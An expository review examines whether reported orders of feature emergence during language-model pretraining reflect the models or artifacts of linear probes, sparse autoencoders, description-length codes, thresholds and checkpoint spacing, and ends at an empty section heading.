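# Whether the measured order of emergence in language model pretraining is an artifact of probes, dictionaries and checkpoint spacing

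## How the order of emergence is measured, and which orders have been reported

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, the network starts with random weights and receives a very large body of text in batches. After each batch, an optimizer changes the weights slightly to make the tokens that appeared in the text more probable. Each change is a training step, and a run takes a hundred thousand steps or more. GPT-type models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Masked models, such as BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, learn to fill in tokens that the training procedure has blanked out in a sentence.

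Language models are pretrained on text without grammatical labels, yet researchers can recover parts of speech, agreement and semantic roles from the finished network. Since about 2018, some have studied when these appear during pretraining. They commonly report that properties of individual tokens appear first, then syntax (how words combine into phrases and sentences), then semantics (what the words mean and who does what to whom). Dating any of these requires a measuring instrument, a rule for what counts as having emerged, and a set of saved training steps, and the choice of each can change the date. It is still unclear how much of the reported order comes from the models and how much from the measurement. Much of the most relevant evidence comes from 2026 preprints on a few openly released model families.

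### Checkpoints and hidden states

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a given training step. Anyone studying a run afterwards can examine only the saved steps, so the save schedule limits how precisely they can date when an ability emerged.

Most of the studies use the *Pythia* suite (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which has sixteen models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within the suite, the models were trained on their data in the same order. The developers saved 154 checkpoints per model, at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so late checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart and the whole run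 covers about 300 billion. The suite has since grown to include models as small as 14 million parameters and nine extra training runs from different random seeds (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025).

Few studies use all 154 Pythia checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used twenty, continuing the doublings from step 1,000 to step 128,000 and adding the final step. *Start Making Sense(s)* used every checkpoint for the smallest model and twenty for the others. Other model families have fewer early checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the first available checkpoint of the Allen Institute for AI's 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model comes after a billion tokens. By that point, a Pythia model has taken about 477 steps and has nine saved checkpoints after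 the initial one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares emergence orders across OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia models, sampled about twenty checkpoints per model and reports a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, that is about 9,500 steps. All ten doubling checkpoints fall within the first such interval, so this spacing would miss any order that emerges in the first few thousand steps.

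Researchers usually examine a checkpoint's hidden states. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers, and the hidden state is the vector for that token after a given layer. In Pythia, these vectors have 512 entries in the smallest of the original models and 5,120 in the largest. After the last layer, the readout, or unembedding matrix, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of hidden states. If grammatical number is a feature in this sense, the hidden states of plural subjects lie further along some direction than those of singular ones.

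### Three instruments

The linear probe is the oldest instrument in common use. A researcher runs sentences with known labels, such as a part of speech for each word, through a frozen checkpoint and collects the hidden states. The researcher then trains a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, to predict the label $y$ from the hidden state $h$, and scores it by its accuracy on new sentences. Training a fresh classifier on every checkpoint gives a plot of scores against training steps. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio (2017) as an influential early case, in which they trained such classifiers separately from the network to see how well each layer's representation supported a task. Information is decodable if a probe can predict it better than suitable baselines, which is a narrower property than being present. The survey describes a nonlinear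 probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages, so a low linear score can mean that the information is present in another form. A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information, since the classifier may pick up something the model never draws on. Information counts as used only if removing or altering it inside the model changes the output in the expected way.

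Sparse dictionaries need no labels. The standard one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i(h) = 0.$$

Each entry in the list is a latent, with a direction $d_i$ and an activation $a_i$. Researchers read the texts on which a latent is most active and give it a name based on what they have in common, such as "plural nouns". They also choose the number of latents, called the dictionary size. To follow a feature through training, they can fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint and match the latents, or fit one crosscoder, a dictionary that covers several checkpoints at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders on Pythia and OLMo models and reported that detectors for specific tokens appeared early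 and more abstract grammatical features appeared later. However, latents are a product of the dictionary's training and may not correspond to features of the model.

The remaining instrument is the model's own output, which requires no extra training. The best-known test material is BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a word or short phrase and of which only one is grammatical. In *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022) give the example "Tracy isn't fired by Jodi's daughter", paired with the same sentence with "muttered" in place of "fired". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Information that shows up in these scores is expressed in the model's output. Output tests also yield a syntax-first order. *Language Models Learn Constructional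 Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested 19 logarithmically spaced checkpoints of Pythia-12B on constructions like the one in its title, and accuracy on their syntax peaked much earlier than accuracy on their meaning.

These instruments may give different dates for the emergence of the same property in the same model. A probe works on the hidden states directly, while an output test also depends on the readout, whose weights are still changing during pretraining. A property could therefore in principle be decodable at one checkpoint and expressed only at a later one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies how the readout weights change.

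### The studies behind the claim

In the first study of this kind, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) measured the order of emergence without linear probes. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that preceded transformers, to model English Wikipedia for 50 epochs, or passes through the corpus. They also trained small LSTMs as taggers. Some predicted parts of speech, some predicted semantic tags, and one predicted a word's topic, defined as which of a hundred Wikipedia articles the word came from. After every epoch, they measured how similar the language model's hidden states were to those of each fully trained tagger.

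Their measure, SVCCA, first uses singular value decomposition to reduce both sets of activations to the dimensions that carry 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the paired directions, one in each network, along which the two sets correlate best. Scores can theoretically range from 0 to 1, but two language models with different starting weights reached only about 0.64, so Saphra and Lopez treated that as the ceiling. In the recurrent layers, the coarse part-of-speech tagger was most similar to the language model. The topic tagger was least similar, and its score took longest to stabilize. For much of training, the language model was less similar to the topic tagger than to a tagger trained on shuffled labels. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns part of speech before topic.

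Saphra and Lopez also tried the more usual method, training a classifier with one nonlinear layer on the hidden states of each epoch. Its accuracy stayed nearly flat over a period in which the language model itself improved a great deal, and they dropped such classifiers as "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics". The field's founding order therefore comes from a paper that rejected a method closely related to the one used to measure most later orders. The order also depended on which word's tag was being studied. All of the results above concern the tag of the *next* word. When Saphra and Lopez compared against taggers for the word just read, the coarse part-of-speech tags no longer consistently ranked first.

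Later papers rely most on *Probing Across Time*, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa-base, a masked language model with 125 million parameters, for a million steps. They kept about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps and more during the first 12,800, and ran five packages of tests on them. One package used linear classifiers trained for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, chunking and syntactic arcs. The other four scored the model's outputs, using BLiMP for grammar, LAMA for facts and some commonsense, CAT for commonsense, and oLMpics for simple reasoning. They dated each ability to the step at which its score reached 97% of its best in the run. The linguistic classifiers reached that threshold at 20% of training and BLiMP at 36%. Most of the factual and commonsense tests took more than half of training, and the model never stably acquired many of the reasoning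 abilities.

Liu and colleagues found the same ranking when they repeated the pretraining on Wikipedia, news and stories, cut to about the same size, and on corpora from 4 to 36 gigabytes. Linguistic knowledge also came early on both kinds of test. But the headline contrast of 20% against more than half compares linear classifiers with output tests, so part of the gap may come from the difference in method. BLiMP, LAMA and CAT all test the model's outputs, which makes BLiMP's 36% the like-for-like figure. Grammar still comes first on that comparison, but by a smaller margin. The 97% rule can also misdate an ability. On one reasoning test, where the model must choose between words like "always" and "never", the model scored best at initialization, so the rule, taken literally, puts that ability at step 0, before any training.

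Another run of RoBERTa shows the syntax-then-semantics order most clearly. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model can predict words well without encoding linguistic structure, mainly by pruning weights. It also probes intermediate checkpoints of a RoBERTa trained on WikiText-103, a much smaller corpus than the one Liu and colleagues used. Probes for part of speech, constituents (phrases such as noun phrases) and dependency trees reached their top scores within 30 to 60 epochs, while probes for named entities and semantic roles (labels for who did what to whom) kept improving after that.

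Nikoulina and colleagues addressed the common objection that a probe's classifier may learn the task by itself from its labeled examples. They argued that because they used classifiers of the same capacity on vectors of the same size, the classifier's contribution is constant and a difference in score reflects a difference in the vectors. This is a reasonable defense when one task is followed across checkpoints, but it is much weaker for an order of emergence, which compares the curves of different tasks. Part-of-speech tagging and semantic role labeling, for example, differ in their label sets, their number of training examples, and how well a classifier can do by memorizing each word's usual label, and the setup doesn't control for these differences.

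Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, ran the largest of these early studies and took the complaint more seriously. They used MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models released with checkpoints from five random seeds over two million steps. The earliest trained checkpoint in the release is at step 20,000, and they found that scores on many tasks were already close to final by then. So they repeated the first 20,000 steps from the same starting weights, on similar data, and saved 29 more checkpoints. This gave them 290 models across the five seeds, which they probed on nine tasks.

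Alongside the usual F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances missed labels against false ones), they computed a codelength. This is the number of bits needed to send all the correct labels to someone who has the hidden states, including the bits that describe the probe itself. The codelength is short when the representation separates the labels cleanly enough for a simple probe, and long when the probe has to memorize them, even if its accuracy is high. They expressed each codelength as a percentage of the one from the random network at step 0, which removes much of what a probe can achieve on an untrained model. This correction matters because the untrained network already scored above 60% F1 for part of speech and for coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

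The steep part of nearly all the curves lay between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the first 0.5% of training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues then found these differences on F1:

| Task | When the probe's score levels off |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic | Above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | Similar to part of speech, with more variance |
| Syntactic dependencies, coreference | Around step 100,000 |
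| Named entities | Still improving after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, natural language inference | Early growth, then a small further rise after step 100,000 |

Some of this fits the standard account that syntax comes before semantics, since entities and inference come late. But topic emerges at the same time as part of speech, whereas Saphra and Lopez found that it came later. Dependencies, which are syntactic, emerge with coreference and well after semantic tags. Timing also varies within tasks. Nouns kept improving after the other parts of speech had leveled off, and among named entities, persons and organizations improved late while times and numbers stopped improving early. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this to open-ended vocabulary, because new names keep appearing during training but the number of determiners is limited. If they are right, the apparent order of syntax before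 semantics is partly an order of closed word classes before open ones, and when a task appears to emerge depends on its mix of labels.

An earlier study found no such order in its probes. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) pretrained ALBERT, a compact BERT variant that shares its weights across layers, for a million steps. They fitted linear classifiers to single layers on two syntactic tasks (part of speech and constituents) and two semantic tasks (coreference and semantic roles). Scores on all four rose together. The syntactic scores rose quickly for about 100,000 steps and then levelled off, while the score for semantic roles peaked near step 150,000 and then fell slightly. BERT and ELECTRA, a related model, showed a similar trend. Chiang and colleagues concluded that semantic and syntactic knowledge develop simultaneously.

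The same paper did find an order in the outputs. ALBERT learned to reproduce function words in its input, such as determiners and prepositions, first, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. It learned to predict masked words in a similar sequence, but more slowly. Frequency explains part of this order, since function words are common, but it did not explain everything in Chiang and colleagues' breakdown. The 50th to 99th most frequent tokens were learned early, but it was hard to tell whether tokens ranked around 300 were learned before those ranked around 1,550.

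The published curves don't show why the ALBERT probe results differ from the others. One possible reason is resolution: if the tasks differ mainly in the first ten thousand steps, as in the BERT runs of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, then curves drawn over a million steps will seem to rise together. The choice of tasks may also explain it, because coreference was close to syntax in the BERT runs too. Or ALBERT, with its shared weights, may develop differently, although the BERT and ELECTRA results are evidence against this.

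### Date, order and abruptness

Papers on emergence tend to claim together that a feature appears at a certain step, that it appears before another feature, and that it appears suddenly. These three claims need different evidence, and one can be true even if another is false.

An emergence date is the training step at which a chosen score meets a chosen rule, such as passing a threshold or rising fastest. With a threshold $\theta$ and saved steps $s_1 < s_2 < \dots$, the measured date is

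$$\hat{t} = \min\{\, s_k : \mathrm{score}(s_k) \ge \theta \,\}.$$

Even with a perfect instrument and a score that only rises, a date of $s_k$ means only that the score crossed the threshold after $s_{k-1}$ and no later than $s_k$. On the MultiBERTs checkpoints as released, a feature that crosses the threshold anywhere in the first 20,000 steps gets the date 20,000. A claim about a date therefore needs closely spaced checkpoints around the crossing. It also needs the instrument's score on an untrained network as a baseline, and a reason for choosing that threshold.

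An order asks for less in one way and more in another. Suppose features A and B have true dates $t_A$ and $t_B$, and the measurement shifts them by errors $e_A$ and $e_B$. If A really comes first, the measured order is still correct as long as

$$t_B - t_A > e_A - e_B.$$

An instrument that dates both features late by the same amount still gets their order right, even if both dates are badly wrong. The order can come out wrong when the error differs between the features. For example, a part-of-speech probe can reach fairly high accuracy from word identity alone, but a semantic-role probe cannot, so a threshold on raw accuracy will tend to make part of speech appear earlier. Coarse checkpoint spacing can also hide the order, because two features that cross the threshold between the same two saved checkpoints cannot be ordered. The inequality also assumes that each feature has one true date.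 If two features grow gradually and their curves intersect, which one is "first" can depend on the threshold chosen.

Abruptness describes the shape of a curve, and of the three claims, it is the most sensitive to checkpoint spacing. A jump between neighboring checkpoints shows only that the change took less time than the gap between them, which may be long. Apparent abruptness also depends on the time axis. In *Subspace Chronicles*, the steep phase from step 1,000 to step 10,000 fills a decade of a logarithmic axis and looks like a slope. On a linear axis of two million steps, the same data would look like a nearly vertical line at the left edge. Both plots are correct, so "sudden" means little unless the axis and checkpoint spacing are stated. The order of two changes can still hold even if their suddenness is an effect of plotting.

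It helps to write a measured date as a function of everything that went into it:

$$\hat{t} = T(\text{model}, \text{instrument}, \text{rule}, \text{saved steps}).$$

An order of emergence is an artifact here if it changes when only the instrument, the rule or the saved steps differ and the model's architecture, training data and random seed stay fixed. If the order changes because the architecture, data or seed changed, that is a finding about models. The test applies to an order as stated. "Syntax becomes linearly decodable before semantics" is a claim about linear decodability, so a different result from output tests would not refute it. "Models learn syntax before semantics" is not tied to any instrument, so it has to hold under all reasonable ones.

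Saphra and Lopez found that part of speech emerged before topic, while Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the two emerged at about the same time. The published results can't show why the findings conflict, because the studies differ in several ways, any of which could be responsible. Saphra and Lopez applied SVCCA to an LSTM, treated topic as a choice among Wikipedia articles, and dated emergence to when a similarity curve settled, with checkpoints only at whole epochs. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied a linear probe to BERT, treated topic as a choice among internet newsgroups, and dated emergence to when a score passed 90% of its final value, with dozens of checkpoints early in training.

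Comparisons within one model are more informative, and *Subspace Chronicles* contains one. It reports both an F1 score and a codelength from probes for the same tasks on the same checkpoints. The two measures gave broadly the same phases of learning and the same rough order of tasks, but they differed on when learning stops. Judged by F1, part of speech was finished near step 10,000, but its codelength kept shrinking well past that point.

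## What the date from a linear probe measures

The date from a linear probe is the first saved checkpoint at which a linear classifier, trained on the model's hidden states for a fixed number of examples, predicts a feature's labels well enough on held-out examples. The researcher supplies everything except the hidden states: the labels, the classifier and how it is fitted, the test examples, and the rule for turning scores into a date. The date therefore depends on these choices as well as on the model, so two features can get different dates for reasons that have little to do with when the model learned them.

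### Labels that follow from the word

The choice of labels can determine whether a feature seems to emerge at all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. With the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy at one middle layer reached 99%. A checkpoint study that used the black and white labels with an 80% threshold would have reported that the model never represented the board.

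Linguistic labels have a more specific problem because many can be predicted from the word alone. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how well labels can be predicted from words alone. They fitted a small two-layer classifier to three kinds of vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT: the word embeddings, which carry no context; the output of the first layer when the weights above the embeddings are random; and the output of the trained first layer. The last column gives the description length, or codelength, of the labels, where shorter is better.

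| Task | Accuracy, embeddings only | Accuracy, random layer | Accuracy, trained layer | Description length, random → trained (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 294 → 192 |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 35 → 27 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 65 → 51 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 106 → 74 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 365 → 212 |
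| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1081 → 570 |

If we dated these features by when accuracy passes 90%, part of speech and named entities would pass on the embeddings alone, dependencies and coreference once a random layer had mixed in some context, and semantic roles only once that layer was trained. Constituents would not pass at all. This puts semantic roles late, as in the familiar order, even though the scores come from one finished model and contain no information about training time. The random network does have an advantage over a real step-0 checkpoint, because Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings underneath it, while a step-0 checkpoint's embeddings are also random.

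### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorizing words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real task. In their part-of-speech control, "walk" might get the tag for a preposition, and it would keep that tag in every sentence. A classifier can learn such labels only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, here at training step $s$:

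$$\mathrm{Sel}(s) = A_{\text{real}}(s) - A_{\text{control}}(s).$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The best reason to prefer linear probes is that they are almost as accurate on real tags but memorize fewer random ones. Still, 71.2% is a lot of memorization, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that even linear probes have more capacity than the task needs.

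Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison. ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than its first on real tags (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy there. The same could happen between two checkpoints. If words become easier or harder to tell apart during training, accuracy on real tags can change even when the model's representation of grammar stays the same.

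Selectivity corrects for the probe's capacity to memorize, so it is useful for choosing a classifier. It is less useful for dating when a property emerges, because the control score it subtracts changes with the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the control score was 75.7% for an untrained network, 71.2% for ELMo's first layer and 65.2% for its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) instead found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a random model. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, like Voita and Titov's, used ELMo's trained word embeddings. In a real pretraining run, control accuracy might therefore rise while the model learns to separate words and fall later as the model mixes in context. Selectivity would then change at both stages even if the real-task score did not.

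Selectivity also doesn't measure how much of the real score comes from word identity. Random tags are arbitrary, but real tags are strongly related to words, so a probe with a selectivity of 26 could still get most tags right from the word alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may be too unlike natural language to serve as a baseline for it. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task about as well as anything can, by returning the label each word had in the training data. A more direct check is to give a classifier the words without the model and see how well it does.

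### Description length

Accuracy measures the share of correct answers but not how hard they were to get. *Subspace Chronicles* reports codelengths from description-length probing, which measures both, because the length of the message that carries the labels must also account for the probe. Voita and Titov calculate the probe's contribution in two ways.

Their online code sends the labels in growing blocks. The sender transmits the first block, 0.1% of the data, at the full cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until the receiver has all $n$ labels. If block $i$ ends at example $t_i$ and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on everything up to that point, the total is

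$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

One code is short when a probe can learn the task from the representation with few examples. The alternative, a variational code, explicitly includes the length needed to describe the probe's weights, measured as the divergence between the distribution of the trained weights and a prior agreed in advance. The two codes gave similar results in the experiments.

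The clearest case for description length comes from the control task on ELMo's embedding layer. The classifier was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The online code, however, was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separates trained from random networks better than accuracy does. Training ELMo's first layer raised part-of-speech accuracy by only 2.1 points but shortened the code by about a third.

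When used for dating, this gives a result that depends less on the size of the probe. The curve can also keep changing after accuracy has stopped rising, as it did for part of speech in *Subspace Chronicles*.

Labels that follow systematically from the word can also get a short code without any use of context. Code lengths aren't comparable across tasks, because they depend on the number of labels and the number of classes. Taking the ratio to the length of a uniform code doesn't solve this. For the trained first layer, that ratio was 58.8 for part of speech and 4.0 for coreference, so a single threshold wouldn't mean the same thing for both. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compare each task with its own step-0 codelength, which is better but leaves open how large a reduction should count as emergence. A short code, like a high accuracy, also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

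### What untrained weights already provide

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) measured how much a randomly initialized network can contribute to a probe's score. They converted computer-aided design sketches into text that lists each line or circle with its coordinates, then ran the text through eight pretrained models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they also tested a network with the same architecture and random weights. One linear probe predicted which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two entities. Another predicted whether the whole sketch had too few, enough or too many constraints. The score was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes.

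| Target | Chance | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two entities (8 classes) | 0.125 | 0.475–0.546 | 0.678–0.720 |
| Constraint status of the sketch (3 classes) | 0.333 | 0.676–0.690 | 0.718–0.739 |

The pretrained scores for the two targets are similar, but pretraining added only 0.041–0.051 to the score for constraint status, compared with 0.174–0.220 for pairwise relations. This is probably because a random network keeps much of its input and combines it nonlinearly. For constraint status, a linear classifier on the raw coordinates scored 0.384, while gradient-boosted trees, which can learn nonlinear combinations, reached 0.695. A linear probe on the random networks scored almost as high as the trees.

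*Subspace Chronicles* described tasks by when they passed 90% of their final score. Liang and colleagues tested finished models rather than checkpoints, but their results can be used to illustrate this rule. For the OLMo-3 7B model, 90% of the final score for constraint status is 0.658. The random network already scored 0.690, so the rule would date the feature to step 0. For pairwise relations, the threshold is 0.648 and the random network scored 0.509, so this feature would seem to emerge later, even though pretraining improved it most.

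Shuffled labels don't show whether a probe would do as well on an untrained network. Liang and colleagues report that the pairwise probes beat probes trained on permuted labels by 0.558–0.597, which puts the permuted score near chance. The random networks' scores of 0.475–0.546 would also look impressive against that baseline. A study of emergence needs both shuffled labels, to test whether a probe can fit meaningless labels, and a random-weights baseline, to test whether the information was available before training. The audit has one data split and one random network per architecture, so differences of a few hundredths warrant caution, but the gap between the two targets is much larger.

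### Probe data, classes and layers

The number of labeled examples used to train a probe can determine the date it gives, because a probe with enough data may overcome a poor representation. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which probes predicted part of speech nearly as well from an untrained recurrent network as from trained ones. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data, those on the trained networks did clearly better. In a checkpoint study, training the probe on more examples would therefore tend to give earlier dates.

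This shift may differ across features. When Hewitt and Liang cut their probes' training data from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and 400, part-of-speech probes became more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dependency probes lost significant accuracy. Cutting the data would probably delay the measured date for dependencies more than the date for part of speech, widening the gap between them. Studies that take each task's labels from a different corpus unintentionally introduce such differences.

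The number of classes matters because it sets the score for guessing, but that score can be hard to define. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested whether Pythia models keep track of pairings given in the prompt. Each prompt listed six entities with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the entities. The tasks came from a pool of 25, so guessing from the whole pool is right 4% of the time. A probe that detects only which six tasks appeared in the prompt, and not how they were paired, would be right 16.7% of the time. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed close to 16.7%, so someone using the 4% baseline would have dated a feature that these models show no good evidence of having. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy rose above 16.7% during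 training.

A transformer also has many layers, and the researcher has to reduce their scores to one number. At Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the gap between the best layer and the last one widened throughout training, reaching 0.317 by the end, so the two would give different curves and possibly different dates. If the researcher chooses the best layer using the same test examples that produce its reported score, that score is likely to be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy ones. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their earlier analyses for this reason. Averaging over layers avoids that bias but gives low scores to features that are confined to a few layers. A binary feature that can be decoded with 95% accuracy in six of sixteen layers, and at chance in the rest, averages 67%.

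### Fresh and frozen probes

Nearly all studies fit a new probe at each checkpoint. The alternative is to fit one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them. The date from a new probe is the first step at which *some* linear direction separates the labels. The date from a probe fitted to the final checkpoint is the first step at which the *final* direction separates them. Apart from fitting error, the best probe for a checkpoint can't do worse there than a probe fitted to another, so the date from new probes should never be later. If one feature's direction settles early and another's keeps rotating, the two methods can put the features in opposite orders, and both orders would be correct because the methods date different events.

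Most evidence on how much this matters comes from outside early pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked frozen and refitted probes while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model went through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe reached 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but how much of the drop came from rotation and how much from lost information remains uncertain, because a refitted linear probe also misses information that has become nonlinear.

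A probe trained at one checkpoint late in pretraining and then frozen can still work fairly well on later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on hidden states to predict whether a model would succeed at a task. A probe from step 200,000 of an OLMo-3 run still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the end of the run, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. However, these probes predict success on benchmarks rather than linguistic features, and both were trained long after the first few thousand steps, when most of the reported orders appear and representations may rotate much more.

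### Sentiment before syntax in OLMo-2

One recent study involves most of these choices, and its order contradicts the usual one. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens), which is unusually fine spacing for an OLMo model. He used four sets of about 200 sentence pairs and trained linear probes to classify which side of a pair a sentence came from, using the sentence's hidden states averaged over all its tokens. He fitted a new probe to each of the 16 layers at each checkpoint. The onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70.

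| Sentence pairs | Example of the contrast | Words-only accuracy | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Compositional moral | bread for a "hungry" / "wealthy" stranger | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Syntax | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

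Syntax came last, 4,000 steps after sentiment, but this apparent reversal of syntax before semantics may reflect how easily each set can be solved from its words alone. The words-only column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains, without using a language model. Ranking the four sets by that accuracy gives exactly the order of their onsets. Reblitz-Richardson points this out and concludes that the onsets don't separate compositional understanding from lexical difficulty. The ranking alone is weak evidence, since four sets would line up this way by chance one time in 24. But there is also a clear reason to expect it, because a probe can solve the sentiment pairs by telling positive adjectives from negative ones.

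The syntax set is hard for the opposite reason. Many of its pairs contain the same words in a different order, as in "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report". Averaging over tokens removes most of the difference:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(w_i) \quad \text{is the same for every ordering of } w_1, \dots, w_n,$$

where $e(w)$ is the embedding of a word. At the embedding layer, the two sentences would have identical averages and no probe could tell them apart. The 16 layers that Reblitz-Richardson measured all come after the embeddings, but each transformer layer adds its output to what it receives, so the early ones should still be dominated by this order-blind part. The onset rule then averages over those layers. This is an inference from the method, which the study doesn't test, although Reblitz-Richardson does note that averaging discards information about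 position. Part-of-speech probes in the earlier studies read each word's own vector and had no such handicap. "Syntax" in those studies also meant labeling words and phrases, whereas here it means detecting an ungrammatical sentence.

So the study provides little evidence that OLMo-2 learns sentiment before syntax. It is better evidence that features recognizable from single words become decodable first, which agrees with the usual order, where token-level features come first.

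The order of the last two sets is also unsettled. Reblitz-Richardson ran the compositional pairs with four different splits into training and test data, and the onsets were at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Syntax was run with one split and had its onset at step 6,000, after two of the compositional onsets and before the other two. The moral-word and sentiment onsets are one checkpoint apart and also come from single runs. The moral-word probe's average accuracy at step 1,000 is 0.760 in the onset results and 0.731 in a later analysis of the same checkpoint, which gives some idea of the noise.

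Reblitz-Richardson has stronger evidence that the model encodes something beyond individual words. The compositional pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the moral difference is in the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. He trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. On the finished model, the probes scored 0.848 and a words-only classifier scored 0.598. In the early checkpoints, this transfer score passed 0.70 by step 3,000, but the ordinary probe's score did not pass it until step 5,000, so the date depends on the test even when the set of sentences is the same.

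The transfer result rules out a memorized list of words, but the probe may still rely on the meanings of individual words. The contrasting words include "protect" and "humiliate", "safe" and "hurt", and "innocent" and "guilty". A probe that had learned a direction from unpleasant to pleasant words could transfer between many of these pairs without combining word meanings. The words-only classifier can't do this because it treats all words as unrelated. A fairer baseline would average the model's own context-free embeddings at the same checkpoint, but the study doesn't report one.

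The study is a single-author preprint, and all four onsets come from one model. Reblitz-Richardson lists three standard controls that he did not run: holding out all pairs with a given word, testing on paraphrases, and building pairs in which surface cues point the wrong way. He argues that the transfer test makes the first and third unnecessary. That may be reasonable for the compositional pairs, but he did not run a transfer test on the other three sets. The surprising order of sentiment and syntax depends on two of those sets.

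### Saturation and the noise test

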